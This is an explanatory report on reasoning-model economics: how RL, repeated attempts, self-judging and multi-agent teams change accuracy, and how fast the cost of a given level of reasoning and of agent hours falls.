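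The base model may still have been able to use such a strategy, because a strategy it uses 2% of the time would be missing from 16 samples 72% of the time. Cheng, Huang and colleagues show mathematically that RL can raise or lower coverage just by changing how often the model picks strategies it already has. The change in coverage depends mainly on the problems that the base model solves about once in k attempts.

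Whether RL gives a model a new ability is partly a matter of degree. A language model gives almost any text at least a tiny probability, so no finite number of failed attempts can prove that it can't produce a solution. If RL raises the chance of success per attempt from one in 100,000 to one in 100, pass@1,024 rises from 1% to nearly 100%. Users can then get a solution that they couldn't practically get before, whether one calls this a new ability or a more reliable old one.

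Studies of models' internals haven't settled the question. *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) finds that RL changes which outputs a model tends to produce but leaves its internal representations of arithmetic errors largely unchanged. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026), however, identifies 13 internal features linked to reasoning that were near zero early in RL and active by the end. The findings concern different parts of the network and can both be true.

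*LUMOS* (2026) suggests that the effect of RL on reasoning depends on model size. It finds that RL's advantage over fine-tuning on written examples narrows from 7 to 32 billion parameters, and interprets this as RL adding new ability to the small model and improving sampling in the large one. But with RL, the 32-billion-parameter model scored about 88% on the GSM8K test, which left little room for an advantage to show.

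The claim that RL can never extend what a model can solve looks too strong for now. Most of the results fit a weaker claim, that in modest runs on small models, RL mainly makes existing solutions more reliable. The maths run on Qwen3-14B used about 1.6 million rollouts, compared with over 100 million for Beam, so these studies are weak evidence about the largest runs. Even if the base model did set the limit, RL could still raise first-attempt accuracy a lot. After RL, Qwen3-14B solved 33% of AIME 2024 problems on the first attempt, while its base model had solved 76% within 256 attempts.

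### Gains outside the training subject

If RL teaches general reasoning, training on maths should help with other subjects. Cheng, Huang and colleagues trained two models on the same maths problems and got different results. The scores are percentages.

| Test | Qwen3-14B before | After RL | Gemma-3-12B before | After RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 14.3 | 33.1 | 25.9 | 28.4 |
| LiveCodeBench (coding) | 29.4 | 35.3 | 30.5 | 30.8 |
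| ACPBench (planning) | 54.3 | 66.1 | 69.3 | 65.0 |
| ToolUse (calling tools) | 30.9 | 22.7 | 43.3 | 52.6 |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 66.2 | 59.6 | 69.3 | 68.1 |

The models moved in opposite directions on planning and tool use. In one failed tool-use task, the trained Qwen model made the correct call, then invented further exchanges and repeated the call. The habit of continuing to work, which is useful in maths, is harmful when the task is to issue one command and stop.

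Fine-tuning Qwen3-14B on 40,000 worked solutions from a larger model raised its AIME 2024 score to 63.0%, far above its score after RL. This fits Yue's finding that a model can learn from a teacher what it doesn't discover through RL. But fine-tuning hurt performance in other subjects much more than RL did, cutting the LiveCodeBench score to 18.8%.

Commercial reasoning models seem to have improved more broadly. Epoch AI compared them with their non-reasoning counterparts and found essentially no gain on about 10% of benchmarks, but gains of more than five points on most of the others. The models barely improved at creative writing or at guessing where a photo was taken. However, benchmarks tend to use tasks with checkable answers, which suit RL best.

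### Fewer tokens for the same answer

The other way to measure quality is to compare how many tokens models use to reach the same result. Nous Research's *Measuring Thinking Efficiency in Reasoning Models* did this in 2025 with simple knowledge questions, maths problems and logic puzzles. Open models generally used 1.5 to 4 times as many tokens as closed ones. On one AIME problem, a version of R1 averaged 3,104 reasoning tokens, while OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b averaged 268.

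Much of the difference was in style. The OpenAI model wrote in clipped phrases with little formatting and checked its result fewer times. Successive versions of the closed models had used fewer tokens, while those of DeepSeek's and Qwen's models had used more. The maths comparison used only six problems, chosen to be easy enough that models wouldn't run out of tokens, so the ratios may not hold for harder work.

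*Ring-Zero* (2026) reports that a trillion-parameter model trained with RL directly from its base model used an average of 6,368 tokens on the AIME problems that it and four other models all solved. Each of the others used more than twice as many. The developers ran this test themselves, and problems that all five models can solve are likely to be the easier ones.

RL doesn't make reasoning shorter by itself. In *When2Think* (2026), versions of the open Olmo-3 models trained with RL used more tokens than fine-tuned versions of the same size. A reward for correct answers doesn't encourage brevity, so developers have to add an incentive for it, as Meta did with the length penalty in its Muse Spark run.

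In *On the Token Value Inequality in Efficient Reasoning* (2026), a 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen model scored 40.7% with 5,890 tokens per problem. After training for efficiency, it scored 42.3% with 2,023 tokens. Methods that simply cut the reasoning short did much worse, and one scored 16.0% with 1,891 tokens. About two-thirds of the original tokens were therefore unnecessary, but the model needed training to leave out the right ones.

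In *Scaling of Capability and Efficiency at Inference Time in Large Reasoning Models*, Laber, Shafi and colleagues (2026) tested whether larger models need fewer steps. They used five models with 1.5 to 70 billion parameters, all distilled from R1. The models added up lists of numbers, checked whether brackets matched, decided whether a string had an even or odd number of ones, and looked up an item in a list. Problem sizes ranged from 2 to 500 items.

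The chance of a correct answer fell roughly exponentially with problem size n:

p(n) = p∞ + (p₀ − p∞) × e^(−n/ν)

Here p₀ is the success rate at size zero, p∞ is the rate that remains on very large problems, and ν sets how quickly the success rate falls as problems grow. For addition, ν rose from 26 numbers in the smallest model to 364 in the largest, roughly in proportion to the number of parameters raised to the power 0.69. Doubling the parameters therefore let a model handle lists about 1.6 times as long.

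The length of correct answers showed no such improvement. On the look-up task, doubling the list made answers about 45% longer, and larger models wrote about as much as smaller ones. Across the four tasks, Laber and colleagues found that model size had at most a weak effect on length, in either direction. They suggest that a procedure such as adding 100 numbers takes a certain number of steps whoever performs it, and that training doesn't reward brevity. All five models also learned from the same teacher, which may have given them similar habits.

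The Olmo-3 models behaved differently on maths word problems, where the 32-billion-parameter version was more accurate than the 7-billion one and used fewer tokens. The type of task may explain the difference. A weaker model has more chances to make a mistake and backtrack in a word problem than in a list of numbers, which it mostly just has to work through.

A model that uses fewer tokens doesn't always use less compute. If all parameters are active, a 32-billion-parameter model needs about 4.6 times as many FLOP per token as a 7-billion-parameter model, so it saves compute only if it solves the problem with less than 22% as many tokens. Among Laber's models, where answers were about equally long, the largest used roughly 47 times as much compute per answer as the smallest. The extra compute can be worthwhile on problems the smallest model can't solve, but is wasted on the rest.

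## What is gained by many attempts or many agents?

A developer can also apply more reasoning to a task by running the model repeatedly or running many copies at once. The copies can share findings as they go, or they can work alone, which leaves the problem of choosing among their answers. Either way, each extra copy usually adds less than the one before.

### Repeated attempts

Suppose a model solves a problem in 2% of its attempts. The chance of at least one success in k independent attempts, called pass@k, is 1 − 0.98ᵏ. This is about 51% for 35 attempts and 87% for 100. The first attempt adds two percentage points, but the hundredth adds only 0.27 because an earlier attempt has probably already succeeded.

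Real tests mix easy and hard problems, which flattens the average curve. For example, a test might have four equal groups of problems, which the model solves in 50%, 5%, 0.5% and 0.05% of its attempts. The model's average pass@1 would be about 14%. The table compares this test with one where the model has a 14% chance of solving each problem.

| Attempts per problem | Pass@k, equal difficulty | Pass@k, mixed difficulty |
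|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14% | 14% |
| 10 | 78% | 36% |
| 100 | nearly 100% | 61% |
| 1,000 | nearly 100% | 85% |

On the mixed test, a few attempts are enough for the easiest group, and later attempts help only with the rest. Each tenfold increase in attempts adds 22 to 25 points, so the curve is almost straight on a logarithmic axis, although no single problem's curve is. The average pass@1 therefore predicts pass@100 poorly. Predicting pass@100 requires the success rate on each problem, and the very low rates, which matter most, take many attempts to measure.

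### Recognizing the right answer

A user benefits from the one success in 100 attempts only if something can pick it out. A complete set of tests can do this for a program, but most checkers make mistakes. If a checker accepts every correct answer and a share f of the wrong ones, the chance that an accepted answer is correct is

p / (p + (1 − p) × f),

where p is the model's success rate per attempt. With p at 2% and f at 1%, 100 attempts produce on average two correct answers and about one wrong answer that passes the check, so an accepted answer is right about two-thirds of the time. With f at 10%, it is right only 17% of the time. The number of attempts doesn't appear in the formula. Extra attempts make it more likely that the checker accepts something, but they don't make the accepted answers any more reliable. Harder problems therefore need more accurate checkers.

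Majority voting takes the model's most common answer, so it needs no checker. It works well when the wrong answers are scattered. For example, if the right answer appears in 30% of attempts and no wrong answer appears in more than 10%, the right answer will win almost any large vote, even though a single attempt usually fails.

But suppose the model gives the same wrong answer in 40% of its attempts. The right answer then wins a vote among 100 attempts only about 11% of the time, compared with 30% for a single attempt. With 1,000 attempts, it almost never wins. As the number of attempts grows, the score on each problem approaches either 100% or zero. The average score therefore levels off at the share of problems on which the right answer is the most common one, even if pass@k keeps rising.

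### ByteDance's system for programming contests

Voting also works poorly for code, because two correct programs can look completely different. Comparing their outputs requires good test inputs, which are hard to generate. The ByteDance system in *Scaling Reasoning Tokens via RL and Parallel Thinking*, published in April 2026, instead uses the model to judge its own programs.

The team began by training a 36-billion-parameter model to solve contest problems in a single chain of thought. As RL went on, the model's reasoning grew longer, and its accuracy rose linearly with the logarithm of its average token count. Each point on that line is a different version of the model, so the trend combines the effects of better and longer reasoning and doesn't show how much a finished model would gain from writing more.

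Two changes to the training improved this relation. The first was to train the model as a judge before training it to write solutions. The judge reads a problem and a program, reasons for about 10,000 tokens and gives a verdict. When answers were limited to 90,000 tokens, the ordinary run levelled off at about 33% accuracy with answers of about 70,000 tokens, while the run that started from the judge reached about 38% at a similar length. The second change was to draw the length limit at random between 60,000 and 90,000 tokens, which made accuracy rise faster with length. Under this random limit, a correct answer of 75,000 tokens earned its reward only half the time, which encouraged shorter solutions without penalizing long failures on hard problems.

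Training on longer chains soon took too much compute. At an average of 100,000 tokens per answer, one training step took about four hours on 256 Nvidia A100 chips, so 100 steps would take almost 17 days. Part of that compute goes to attention, the operation that lets each new token draw on all the earlier ones. Attention's total compute grows with the square of the chain's length, so ten chains of 100,000 tokens need only a tenth as much attention compute as one chain of a million tokens.

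The team therefore spread the reasoning over many shorter pieces:

1. Sixteen threads each write a solution without seeing the others' work.
2. The model judges each solution several times, reasoning afresh each time. If all the verdicts are positive, the thread stops.
3. Otherwise, the program picks one negative verdict at random and the model revises its solution in light of that criticism. The thread then goes back to judging, for up to 16 rounds in all.
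4. Once every thread has finished, the program ranks the solutions from all rounds by their number of positive verdicts and submits the top one. It settles ties in favour of earlier rounds, because a mistaken criticism can lead the model to spoil a correct solution.

The team also trained the model on this whole sequence, rewarding solutions that passed the tests and verdicts that agreed with the test results. This gave the model practice in judging the kind of solutions it was currently writing and revising them in response to its own criticism.

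On 456 hard contest problems, the system's single submitted answer was correct as often as at least one of 16 attempts by the underlying RL model was, so the system's pass@1 matched the model's pass@16. The system also beat GPT-5 at its high effort setting. Revision can solve a problem that all the first attempts got wrong, and the ranking can miss a correct solution, so the match doesn't show that the system always found the correct program among 16 attempts.

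The system used an average of 7.6 million tokens per problem. Sixteen ordinary attempts of about 70,000 tokens each would use 1.1 million, so judging and revising, which the system needed because it had no perfect checker, took roughly six times as many tokens as the first attempts.

By the end of its separate training, the judge recognized about 96% of correct solutions, about 89% of the solutions it accepted were correct, and about 89% of all its verdicts were right. Together, these figures imply that it still accepted roughly a quarter of wrong solutions. If its error rates stayed the same on problems where only a third of the solutions are correct, a single positive verdict would be right less than two-thirds of the time. Asking for several verdicts helps, but less if the model overlooks the same bug each time.

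### When agents share their work

ByteDance's threads don't exchange ideas. Epoch AI's *Why future AI agents will be trained to work together* (2025) argues for agents that do. Such agents can divide a task, tell each other which approaches look promising, and keep separate contexts. If a job has five independent parts of 50,000 tokens each, a single agent starts the last part with 200,000 tokens of unrelated work in its context. Five agents can each start with an empty context and finish in about a fifth of the time.

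Epoch AI cites Claude Research, an Anthropic product that coordinates several copies of Claude. The product outperformed a single Claude Opus 4 agent by 90.2% on Anthropic's internal test but used 3.75 times as many tokens, so the comparison doesn't separate the benefit of cooperation from the benefit of more reasoning.

Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes an experiment that comes closer to separating them. Anthropic gave 45 agents a shared forum and asked them to find security vulnerabilities in 15 open-source projects. The agents reviewed each other's findings, and a separate agent decided which were valid and new. For comparison, independent agents searched assigned sections of the code.

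With Claude Mythos Preview, the group found 266 vulnerabilities using 27 million tokens, and the independent agents found 21 using 6.5 million. The group found about three times as many per token, but roughly half of its findings were outside the core directories where the independent agents had to look. Anthropic considers the two methods comparable in tokens per vulnerability within those directories.

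"Comparable" describes these rates only loosely. Half of the group's 266 findings over 27 million tokens is 4.9 per million, against 3.2 for the independent agents. The group also used some of its tokens to search elsewhere, so its rate within the core code may have been higher still. But a count of 21 from one setup is too small to measure a difference of this size well. The larger advantage came from letting the group decide where to look, which a developer could also let independent agents do. Anthropic did see the group's agents build tools and specialize in particular kinds of search, and expects such groups to outperform independent agents in future.

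The independent agents and the group found only 12 of the same vulnerabilities. The independent agents also found nine that the group missed, even though the group used four times as many tokens.

*Test-Time Compute Scales Better with Parallel Agent Teams* (2026) provides stronger evidence that sharing helps. It compares three ways to use a fixed number of agents: as individuals, as several separate teams, or as one big team. The first two methods keep only the best result. Several teams beat both alternatives, and their lead over individuals grew with the budget.

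Dividing 100 agents into ten teams of ten can work better than running them all independently or as a single team. If scores follow a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the best of ten independent results averages μ + 1.54σ, and the best of 100 averages μ + 2.51σ. Using ten teams therefore loses about one standard deviation because there are fewer results to choose from. If individuals and teams have the same spread, the best team will still score higher on average than the best individual whenever cooperation raises the mean score by more than that. A single team of 100 produces only one result, so it can't benefit from choosing the best of several.

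The evidence for larger teams is limited. Teams of more than ten agents worked on only four tasks, with one to five runs at each size. Choosing the best team also requires a reliable check of the results, so cooperation doesn't remove the need to recognize a correct answer.

### When sharing doesn't help

A group whose members each have part of the information can make worse decisions than one agent that has all of it. In another of Anthropic's tests, groups of four agents chose between two options, such as candidates for a job. The facts they all knew favoured the wrong option, and the facts that pointed to the right one were spread among them. Groups of Claude Mythos 5 agents chose correctly about 85% of the time, compared with 17–36% for groups of other Claude models. Single agents with all the facts scored close to 100%. When groups chose wrongly, the agents had failed to mention the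 facts that pointed to the right option or had given them too little weight.

Copies of a model also tend to have the same ideas. When 30 agents started building a game together, 18 created a branch of the code with the same name. When Anthropic asked a group of agents to each make something impressive, more than half built one of the same two kinds of program, even though they could communicate. This limits what extra copies can add, because a hundred copies that all take the same wrong approach to a problem are hardly better than one.

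Agents can also interfere with each other when they work on the same code. Anthropic had groups of 10 to 80 agents build a fantasy game in 12 hours. With two older models, the share of proposed code changes that made it into the game fell steeply as the groups grew. At 80 agents, these models proposed 876 and 980 changes and left most of them unfinished. The newer Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview avoided conflicts mainly by having each agent keep to its own files. Only Sonnet 5 both shared code and completed most of its changes, and all the models built poor games. *Avalon-M1* (2026) reports a similar problem in organizations of agents, where public communication grew faster than the number of agents and code output grew more slowly.

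The benefit of coordination also seems to depend on how good a single agent already is. *Avalon-M1* cites a comparison of five team designs in 260 configurations, with equal tools and compute, in which the gain from coordination shrank as the single agent got stronger. Earlier research on tasks without a user produced a rule that predicts coordination helps when a single agent scores below about 45% and hurts when it scores above. Yang and Shi (2026) tested this rule on tasks in which agents serve a user, in *Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Pay When Agents Serve Users?*

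In the two cases where the rule predicted a benefit, the multi-agent system scored 13 and 22 points lower than a single agent. Without a budget limit, it at best matched the single agent, while using 5.5 times that agent's median number of tokens. The extra agents didn't measurably reduce harmful changes to the database, and more runs ended with the budget used up or no action taken. This is evidence against one team design on one kind of task. Customer service has little work to divide among agents, unlike a search through 15 software projects.

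Cooperation between agents may become more useful when a job no longer fits in one context window. Ord notes that GPT-5.6 Sol can read a million tokens at once, after which a single agent has to continue from a compressed summary. He guesses that reasoning beyond that point would bring slightly smaller gains. Ten agents that each stop at 900,000 tokens would avoid this, but they could read only summaries of one another's work. Ord therefore thinks the group probably has some advantage, but he finds it hard to determine.

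### How fast the returns diminish

Economists use an exponent, λ, to describe what a group loses to overlap and coordination. N workers complete a task N^λ times as fast as one, so λ measures how well the task can be divided among them. At λ = 1, ten workers are ten times as fast as one, and at λ = 0 they are no faster.

Ord applied this measure to groups of AI agents in a late-2026 post. He estimates a λ of 0.5 to 0.7 for groups of GPT-5.6 Sol agents, in line with estimates for human teams, according to Understanding AI's *Why agent swarms could be the next “scaling law”*. The table shows what these values imply if every agent works the whole time and uses tokens at the same rate.

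| Agents | Speed-up, λ = 0.5 | Speed-up, λ = 0.7 | Total tokens compared with one agent, λ = 0.5 | Total tokens compared with one agent, λ = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3.2 times | 5 times | 3.2 times | 2 times |
| 100 | 10 times | 25 times | 10 times | 4 times |
| 10,000 | 100 times | 631 times | 100 times | 16 times |

A group of 100 agents thus does the work 10 to 25 times as fast, for 4 to 10 times the tokens. The last row is a long extrapolation, but OpenAI has run a group of that size. According to Naam's *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?*, OpenAI used around 10,000 agents for 88 hours on the Navier–Stokes problem, an open question in mathematics, which is equivalent to one agent running for about 100 years.

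If Ord's range held at that scale, 1,000 agents would have needed 12 to 18 days instead of less than four, and used a third to a half as many tokens. Understanding AI quotes Noam Brown as saying that OpenAI has no evidence that 10,000 agents were necessary, because repeating the experiment with fewer was too expensive. He gave less than 10% of the credit to using many agents and most of it to the strength of the model.

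In Anthropic's tests of Claude Opus 5.5, the largest improvement came from going from one agent to ten. Adding more agents beyond that mostly increased speed rather than the ability to solve harder problems. With two hours to work, 100 agents did far better than 10 or 30, but the smaller groups caught up when they had more time.

Naam argues that this pattern is general. He reads the clearest experiments with larger teams as showing logarithmic or even weaker gains on hard problems, and contrasts them with the assumptions in forecasts of AI research. One 2026 model assumes that doubling the effective research labour makes software improve about 2.6 times as fast. With Ord's λ, doubling the number of agents makes the work only 1.4 to 1.6 times as fast.

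However, Understanding AI describes a September 2026 paper from Microsoft Research and UC Berkeley in which teams outscored single agents on certain benchmarks, even when the single agents had plenty of time. One task was completed only by a team. Teams had the greatest advantage on long tasks where agents could check their progress. AI research partly fits this description, so its λ could be higher than Ord's range. Developers have also only recently begun to train models to work together, and Brown says that earlier reasoning models, which had learned to think alone, were distracted by messages from other agents.

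In another late-2026 post, Ord asks whether an AI gains as much from ten times the tokens as a person gains from ten times the time. λ doesn't measure this, because it compares a group of agents with one agent. A group of agents could share work as well as a human team does even if each agent gained less from extra time than a person would.

### Totals across many tasks

Total reasoning can also grow across a whole project or company. In Epoch AI's FrontierMath Erdős runs, models solved two problems under the fixed budget and five across all attempts. The attempts cost over $220,000 in total, or at least $44,000 per problem solved. Like pass@k, the count of five includes a problem if any attempt solved it. The cost must include the failed attempts too, since nobody knew beforehand which ones would work.

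In its July 2026 announcement of GPT-5.6, quoted in *Better Call Sol The Workhorse*, OpenAI reported that internal token use by its agents had risen about 22-fold over the previous six months, and that the share of its research compute used to run coding models had risen 100-fold. OpenAI cautions that these figures don't measure research progress.

Naam reports that token use per researcher at OpenAI rose 124-fold, while the output OpenAI has counted, experiments per researcher, rose by only 60%. Tokens per experiment therefore rose about 78-fold. He adds that OpenAI's models needed human help on much shorter research tasks than their coding scores had suggested.

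These ratios probably understate what the tokens contributed. Experiments need chips as well as ideas and code, so a shortage of chips could limit the number of experiments however many agents are available. Agents may also have made each experiment larger or better designed, which would not show up in a count of experiments. And as tokens get cheaper, it makes sense for researchers to use them on less valuable work, such as an extra check of some code. Even so, research clearly did not increase 124-fold with the number of tokens.

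## How fast does a given level of reasoning get cheaper?

Fortune (2026) reported in June that the price of a token has fallen by more than 90% since 2023, but spending on language models has gone up. Reasoning models and agents use many more tokens per task than earlier models did, so the price of a token is a poor guide to the cost of completing a task.

### Token prices and task costs

Suppose a developer charges $10 per million tokens for a model that writes 20,000 tokens on a task, so the task costs 20 cents. The developer's next model costs $1 per million tokens but writes 100,000 tokens on the same task, so the task now costs 10 cents. The price per token has fallen tenfold, but the cost of the task has only halved because the new model writes five times as many tokens.

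A task can get cheaper even when the price per token rises. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) compares two OpenAI models at a score of about 27% on FrontierMath. In April 2025, o4-mini at high effort needed about 43 million output tokens to reach that score. In December, GPT-5.2 at low effort needed about 5 million. The cost fell only about threefold, which implies that the newer model cost nearly three times as much per token.

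An agent's cost also depends on the type of tokens it uses. Providers charge much less for the text that an agent rereads at every step, known as cached input, because they have stored the calculations for it. *Can your AI agent be cheaper?* (2026) breaks down the token use and cost of coding agents at the list prices of Kimi K3, an open model. At low effort, cached input made up 90% of the tokens but 27% of the cost. Output made up less than 4% of the tokens but 54% of the cost, so an output token cost about 50 times as much as a cached one. Halving only the output would therefore cut the cost by about a quarter and the number of tokens by less than 2%.

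Average prices across many customers also depend on which models they choose. American businesses paid an average of $1.15 per million tokens in March and 68 cents by September, according to data from the corporate spending platform Ramp reported by Fortune (2026). But frontier models' share of usage fell from 53% to 45% between early August and September. Some of the drop in the average price probably came from customers moving to weaker models, which doesn't make a given level of reasoning cheaper.

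### Where the savings come from

Developers and chip makers can lower every factor in the cost of a task, from the number of attempts to the dollars per FLOP.

New chips lower the cost per FLOP, but generating text one token at a time also depends heavily on how fast a chip can read its memory and exchange data with other chips. Counting arithmetic operations can therefore miss part of the improvement. According to a November 2026 item in Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, the world's capacity to run agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while its capacity for 8-bit arithmetic grew 2.6-fold.

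Better serving software gets more tokens out of the same chips. In speculative decoding, a small model predicts the next several tokens and the large model checks them all at once, which is faster than generating them one by one. Other methods compress the stored calculations for earlier tokens or skip some comparisons between distant parts of a text.

Smaller models use fewer FLOP per token, and with better training, a small model can match an older large one. Distillation from a stronger model speeds this up. Training can also shorten the reasoning, as it did in the token-efficiency studies of small open models. Epoch AI cites a commercial example, in which Anthropic made Claude's reasoning much less wordy between Sonnet 3.7 and Sonnet 4.

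Competition can also lower prices without any technical progress, by forcing companies to accept smaller profit margins. In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) tried to separate this effect from improvements in hardware and algorithms. They assumed that the price of an open-weight model stays close to the cost of the chips, because anyone can run one. They divided the fall in price among open models by the improvement in hardware and attributed the rest to algorithms, including better training data and distillation. If prices fell further when they included closed models, they attributed the difference to competition.

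| Annual factor | GPQA Diamond | Mock AIME |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| Algorithms | 3.2 | 3.3 |
| Competition | 1.2 | 2.5 |
| Total (product of the three) | 5.3 | 11.7 |

The estimates for algorithms agree well across the two tests, but all the numbers are rough. The 90% confidence interval for the total runs from 2.4 to 11.5 on GPQA Diamond and from 5.3 to 25.9 on AIME. The factor for competition also includes any technical advantage that closed models have gained over open ones.

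### Why estimates of the speed disagree

Published estimates of how much prices fall in a year range from less than twofold to 900-fold. The largest estimates come from a 2025 study by Epoch AI, which tracked the price per token of the cheapest model that reached a given score. Its median was a 50-fold fall per year, or 200-fold using only data from after January 2024, according to the notes to Miessler's essay *What Happens When AI Stops Being Artificially Cheap*.

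Gundlach's team calculated the cost of running a whole benchmark by multiplying each model's token prices by the number of tokens it used. *The plunging price of thought* (Roodman, 2026), a later Epoch AI report, used the lowest cost of reaching each score on five benchmarks of maths, science and games. *The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) used list prices for all the models on sale and estimated how they would have changed if the models' capability had stayed the same.

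| Source | What it prices | Period | Annual fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI's 2025 study | Tokens from the cheapest model at a fixed score | From 2023 | 9 to 900 times, median 50 |
| Roodman | Cheapest way to reach a fixed score | From 2023 | 13 times |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Running a benchmark at a fixed score | April 2024 to November 2025 | 5 to 10 times |
| Zhu | Tokens from all models, adjusted for capability | January 2025 to July 2026 | 1.7 times |

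Part of the gap between the first row and the next two comes from counting tokens. Reasoning models often have a low price per token but use many tokens, so that price makes them look cheaper to use than they are. Epoch AI now says its 2025 study is not ideal evidence about the cost of reasoning, because it didn't account for reasoning models and was probably unusually vulnerable to benchmark contamination (test questions leaking into the training data).

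Gundlach and colleagues also suggest that prices may have fallen unusually fast in 2023, before their data begin. The 200-fold figure for the period after January 2024 is evidence against that explanation.

The speed also depends on how long ago a model first reached the score. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, found that the cost of a newly reached score falls at first by 75-fold a year, slowing to 4.7-fold a year two years later. One possible reason they give is that companies can charge a premium for a new capability until competitors catch up. Gundlach's team saw a similar pattern on GPQA Diamond, where the price of reaching the highest range of scores fell 31-fold a year and the price of reaching the lowest fell 1.7-fold. A study that concentrates on recent, high scores will therefore find faster falls.

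Roodman and Bye's main example comes from this early, fast period. Scoring 75% on GPQA Diamond cost about 30 cents per question with an OpenAI model released on 31 January 2025. Less than 18 months later, it cost 0.04 cents with GPT-5.6 Luna, a 725-fold fall and much faster than their average. They call the older model o3, but o3 came out in April 2025, and the date they give fits o3-mini.

Zhu's estimate is much lower because it tracks prices across models on sale, not just the price paid by a customer who always switches to the cheapest model that can do the job. Most models cost more than that. Gundlach's estimates of how fast prices fall also dropped when the team included models that earlier ones had already beaten on both price and score, from a factor of 5.3 to 3.8 a year on GPQA Diamond and from 11.7 to 7.0 on AIME.

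In Zhu's data, the average list price of the models rose by about 7% a year. The adjusted price fell by 40% a year only because newer models were more capable. Existing models became 7% cheaper a year, so a customer who never switched models got little of the saving. Half the total fall happened in two months, February and September 2025, when several cheap and capable models arrived. The index did not fall between January and July 2026.

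Zhu's result also depends on how far apart the models are in capability, which is harder to measure than their order. Six of the benchmarks used to link older models with newer ones showed signs consistent with contamination. Removing them left the ranking almost unchanged but reduced the annual fall to around 30%. If newer models had seen some of the test questions, the original scale would have exaggerated their improvement and made them look like better value.

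Zhu found no clear trend in the cost of a completed task. One version of the index falls by about 38% a year and another more than doubles, depending on which months are used to calculate it, but the margins of error for both include no change. The main problem is that the token counts were measured only once, in July or August 2026, and Zhu had to apply them to the earlier months. The first version of the paper reported a per-task result, which Zhu withdrew in the November revision. The data also cover only 14 of the 87 models that were the cheapest at some score in Epoch AI's later study, so they can't confirm or refute its 13-fold fall.

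For a user who is free to switch models, the best-supported estimate is that the price of a given level of reasoning falls by a factor of 5 to 13 a year, at least on benchmarks with short, checkable questions. The evidence for software engineering is much weaker. Gundlach's team used 13 data points to estimate a 4.7-fold fall on SWE-bench Verified, with a confidence interval from a 1.5-fold rise to a 32-fold fall.

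### The best score keeps getting more expensive

These cost declines are for a fixed score. In Gundlach's data, the cost of running the top-scoring model rose by a factor of 3 to 18 each year, because the top models were larger and reasoned for longer. If the price of inference falls tenfold but the next small gain requires a hundred times as much inference, the record score becomes ten times as expensive.

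OpenAI's first o3 result on ARC-AGI was an extreme case, at about $3,000 per task. If the cost of matching it fell fivefold each year, it would be $120 after two years. At tenfold a year it would be $30, and at thirteenfold about $18. These projections use rates from other benchmarks, and the actual fall could be much larger if a later model solved the puzzles with far less reasoning. A fair comparison would also need to use the same puzzles, permit the same number of answers and price both runs the same way.

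### What agents cost per hour of human work

The cost of agents is harder to track because their tasks are getting longer. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, measures this growth by the time horizon, usually at a 50% success rate. It times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and runs each model on the same tasks. A model with a two-hour horizon succeeds at half of the tasks that take a skilled person two hours, but it may finish them in minutes.

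METR wants to know the best a model can do, so it gives the model enough compute for its performance to level off. Ord, in *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?*, asks what happens to the cost as horizons grow. He defines an agent's hourly cost as

hourly cost = cost of attempting a task at the model's time horizon / length of that horizon

If horizons and total costs both triple each year, the hourly cost stays the same and agents remain as competitive with people as before. If total costs grow faster than horizons, each new record is less useful in practice than it appears.

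Ord estimated these costs from a METR chart of how each model's time horizon grows with spending per task. On the chart, a human software engineer costs about $120 an hour.

| Model | Task length | Hourly cost | Share of human cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | at its cheapest point | $0.40 | 0.3% |
| Grok 4 | where its performance levels off | $13 | 11% |
| GPT-5 | 45 minutes | $13 | 11% |
| GPT-5 | 2 hours | $120 | 100% |
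| o3 | at its cheapest point | $40 | 33% |
| o3 | 1.5 hours | $350 | 292% |

For GPT-5, these figures come to about $10 for a 45-minute task and $240 for a two-hour task. The longer task takes a person 2.7 times as long but costs about 25 times as much to run on the model. o3 costs about $525 per attempt at a 1.5-hour task, compared with $180 for a person, and fails half the time.

Each curve has what Ord calls a sweet spot, where the hourly cost is lowest. Before this point, a 10% increase in spending extends the horizon by more than 10%, so the hourly cost falls. After it, the horizon grows more slowly than spending. Ord also marks a second point, where a 10% increase in spending extends the horizon by only 1%. If returns stayed at that level, doubling the horizon would take about 1,000 times as much spending.

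Models with longer horizons tended to cost more per hour at both points. Ord considers this moderate evidence that hourly costs are rising exponentially and that real-world use will fall further and further behind METR's trend.

The evidence is thin, however. The chart shows only a handful of models, and Ord compared their costs with their horizons, not with their release dates. The OpenAI models have the highest costs in his analysis, but METR's prices for them were estimates based on o1, and Ord suspects they were several times too high. A newer model also isn't always more expensive per hour. Grok 4, released in July 2025, had the same lowest hourly cost as Claude 3.5 Sonnet from 2024.

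### Longer tasks or poorer value?

Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research argues that a rise in the cost of agents' tasks doesn't necessarily mean progress depends on ever more inference, since a person also costs twice as much for a job that takes twice as long. He expects an agent's costs to rise in proportion to task length at first, with returns diminishing only as tasks approach the limit of what the model can do. The useful measure is therefore the agent's cost as a share of the human cost of the same task.

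In this invented example, a person costs $120 an hour, and two possible successors can both do much longer tasks than the original model.

| | Longest task | AI cost | Human cost | AI's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 1 hour | $6 | $120 | 5% |
| Successor A | 4 hours | $24 | $480 | 5% |
| Successor B | 4 hours | $240 | $480 | 50% |

Both successors cost more per task than the original. A developer could repeat A's improvement many times without making the model less competitive with people. Repeating B's improvement even once would bring the AI's cost to five times the human cost, because its share of the human cost would rise tenfold again. Greenblatt would attribute B's gain to inference scaling and A's to larger tasks. He suspected that most progress in 2025 was like A's, with some exceptions, such as the models that reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical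 Olympiad. But he used made-up curves, which illustrate what to measure but aren't evidence of which kind of progress was more common.

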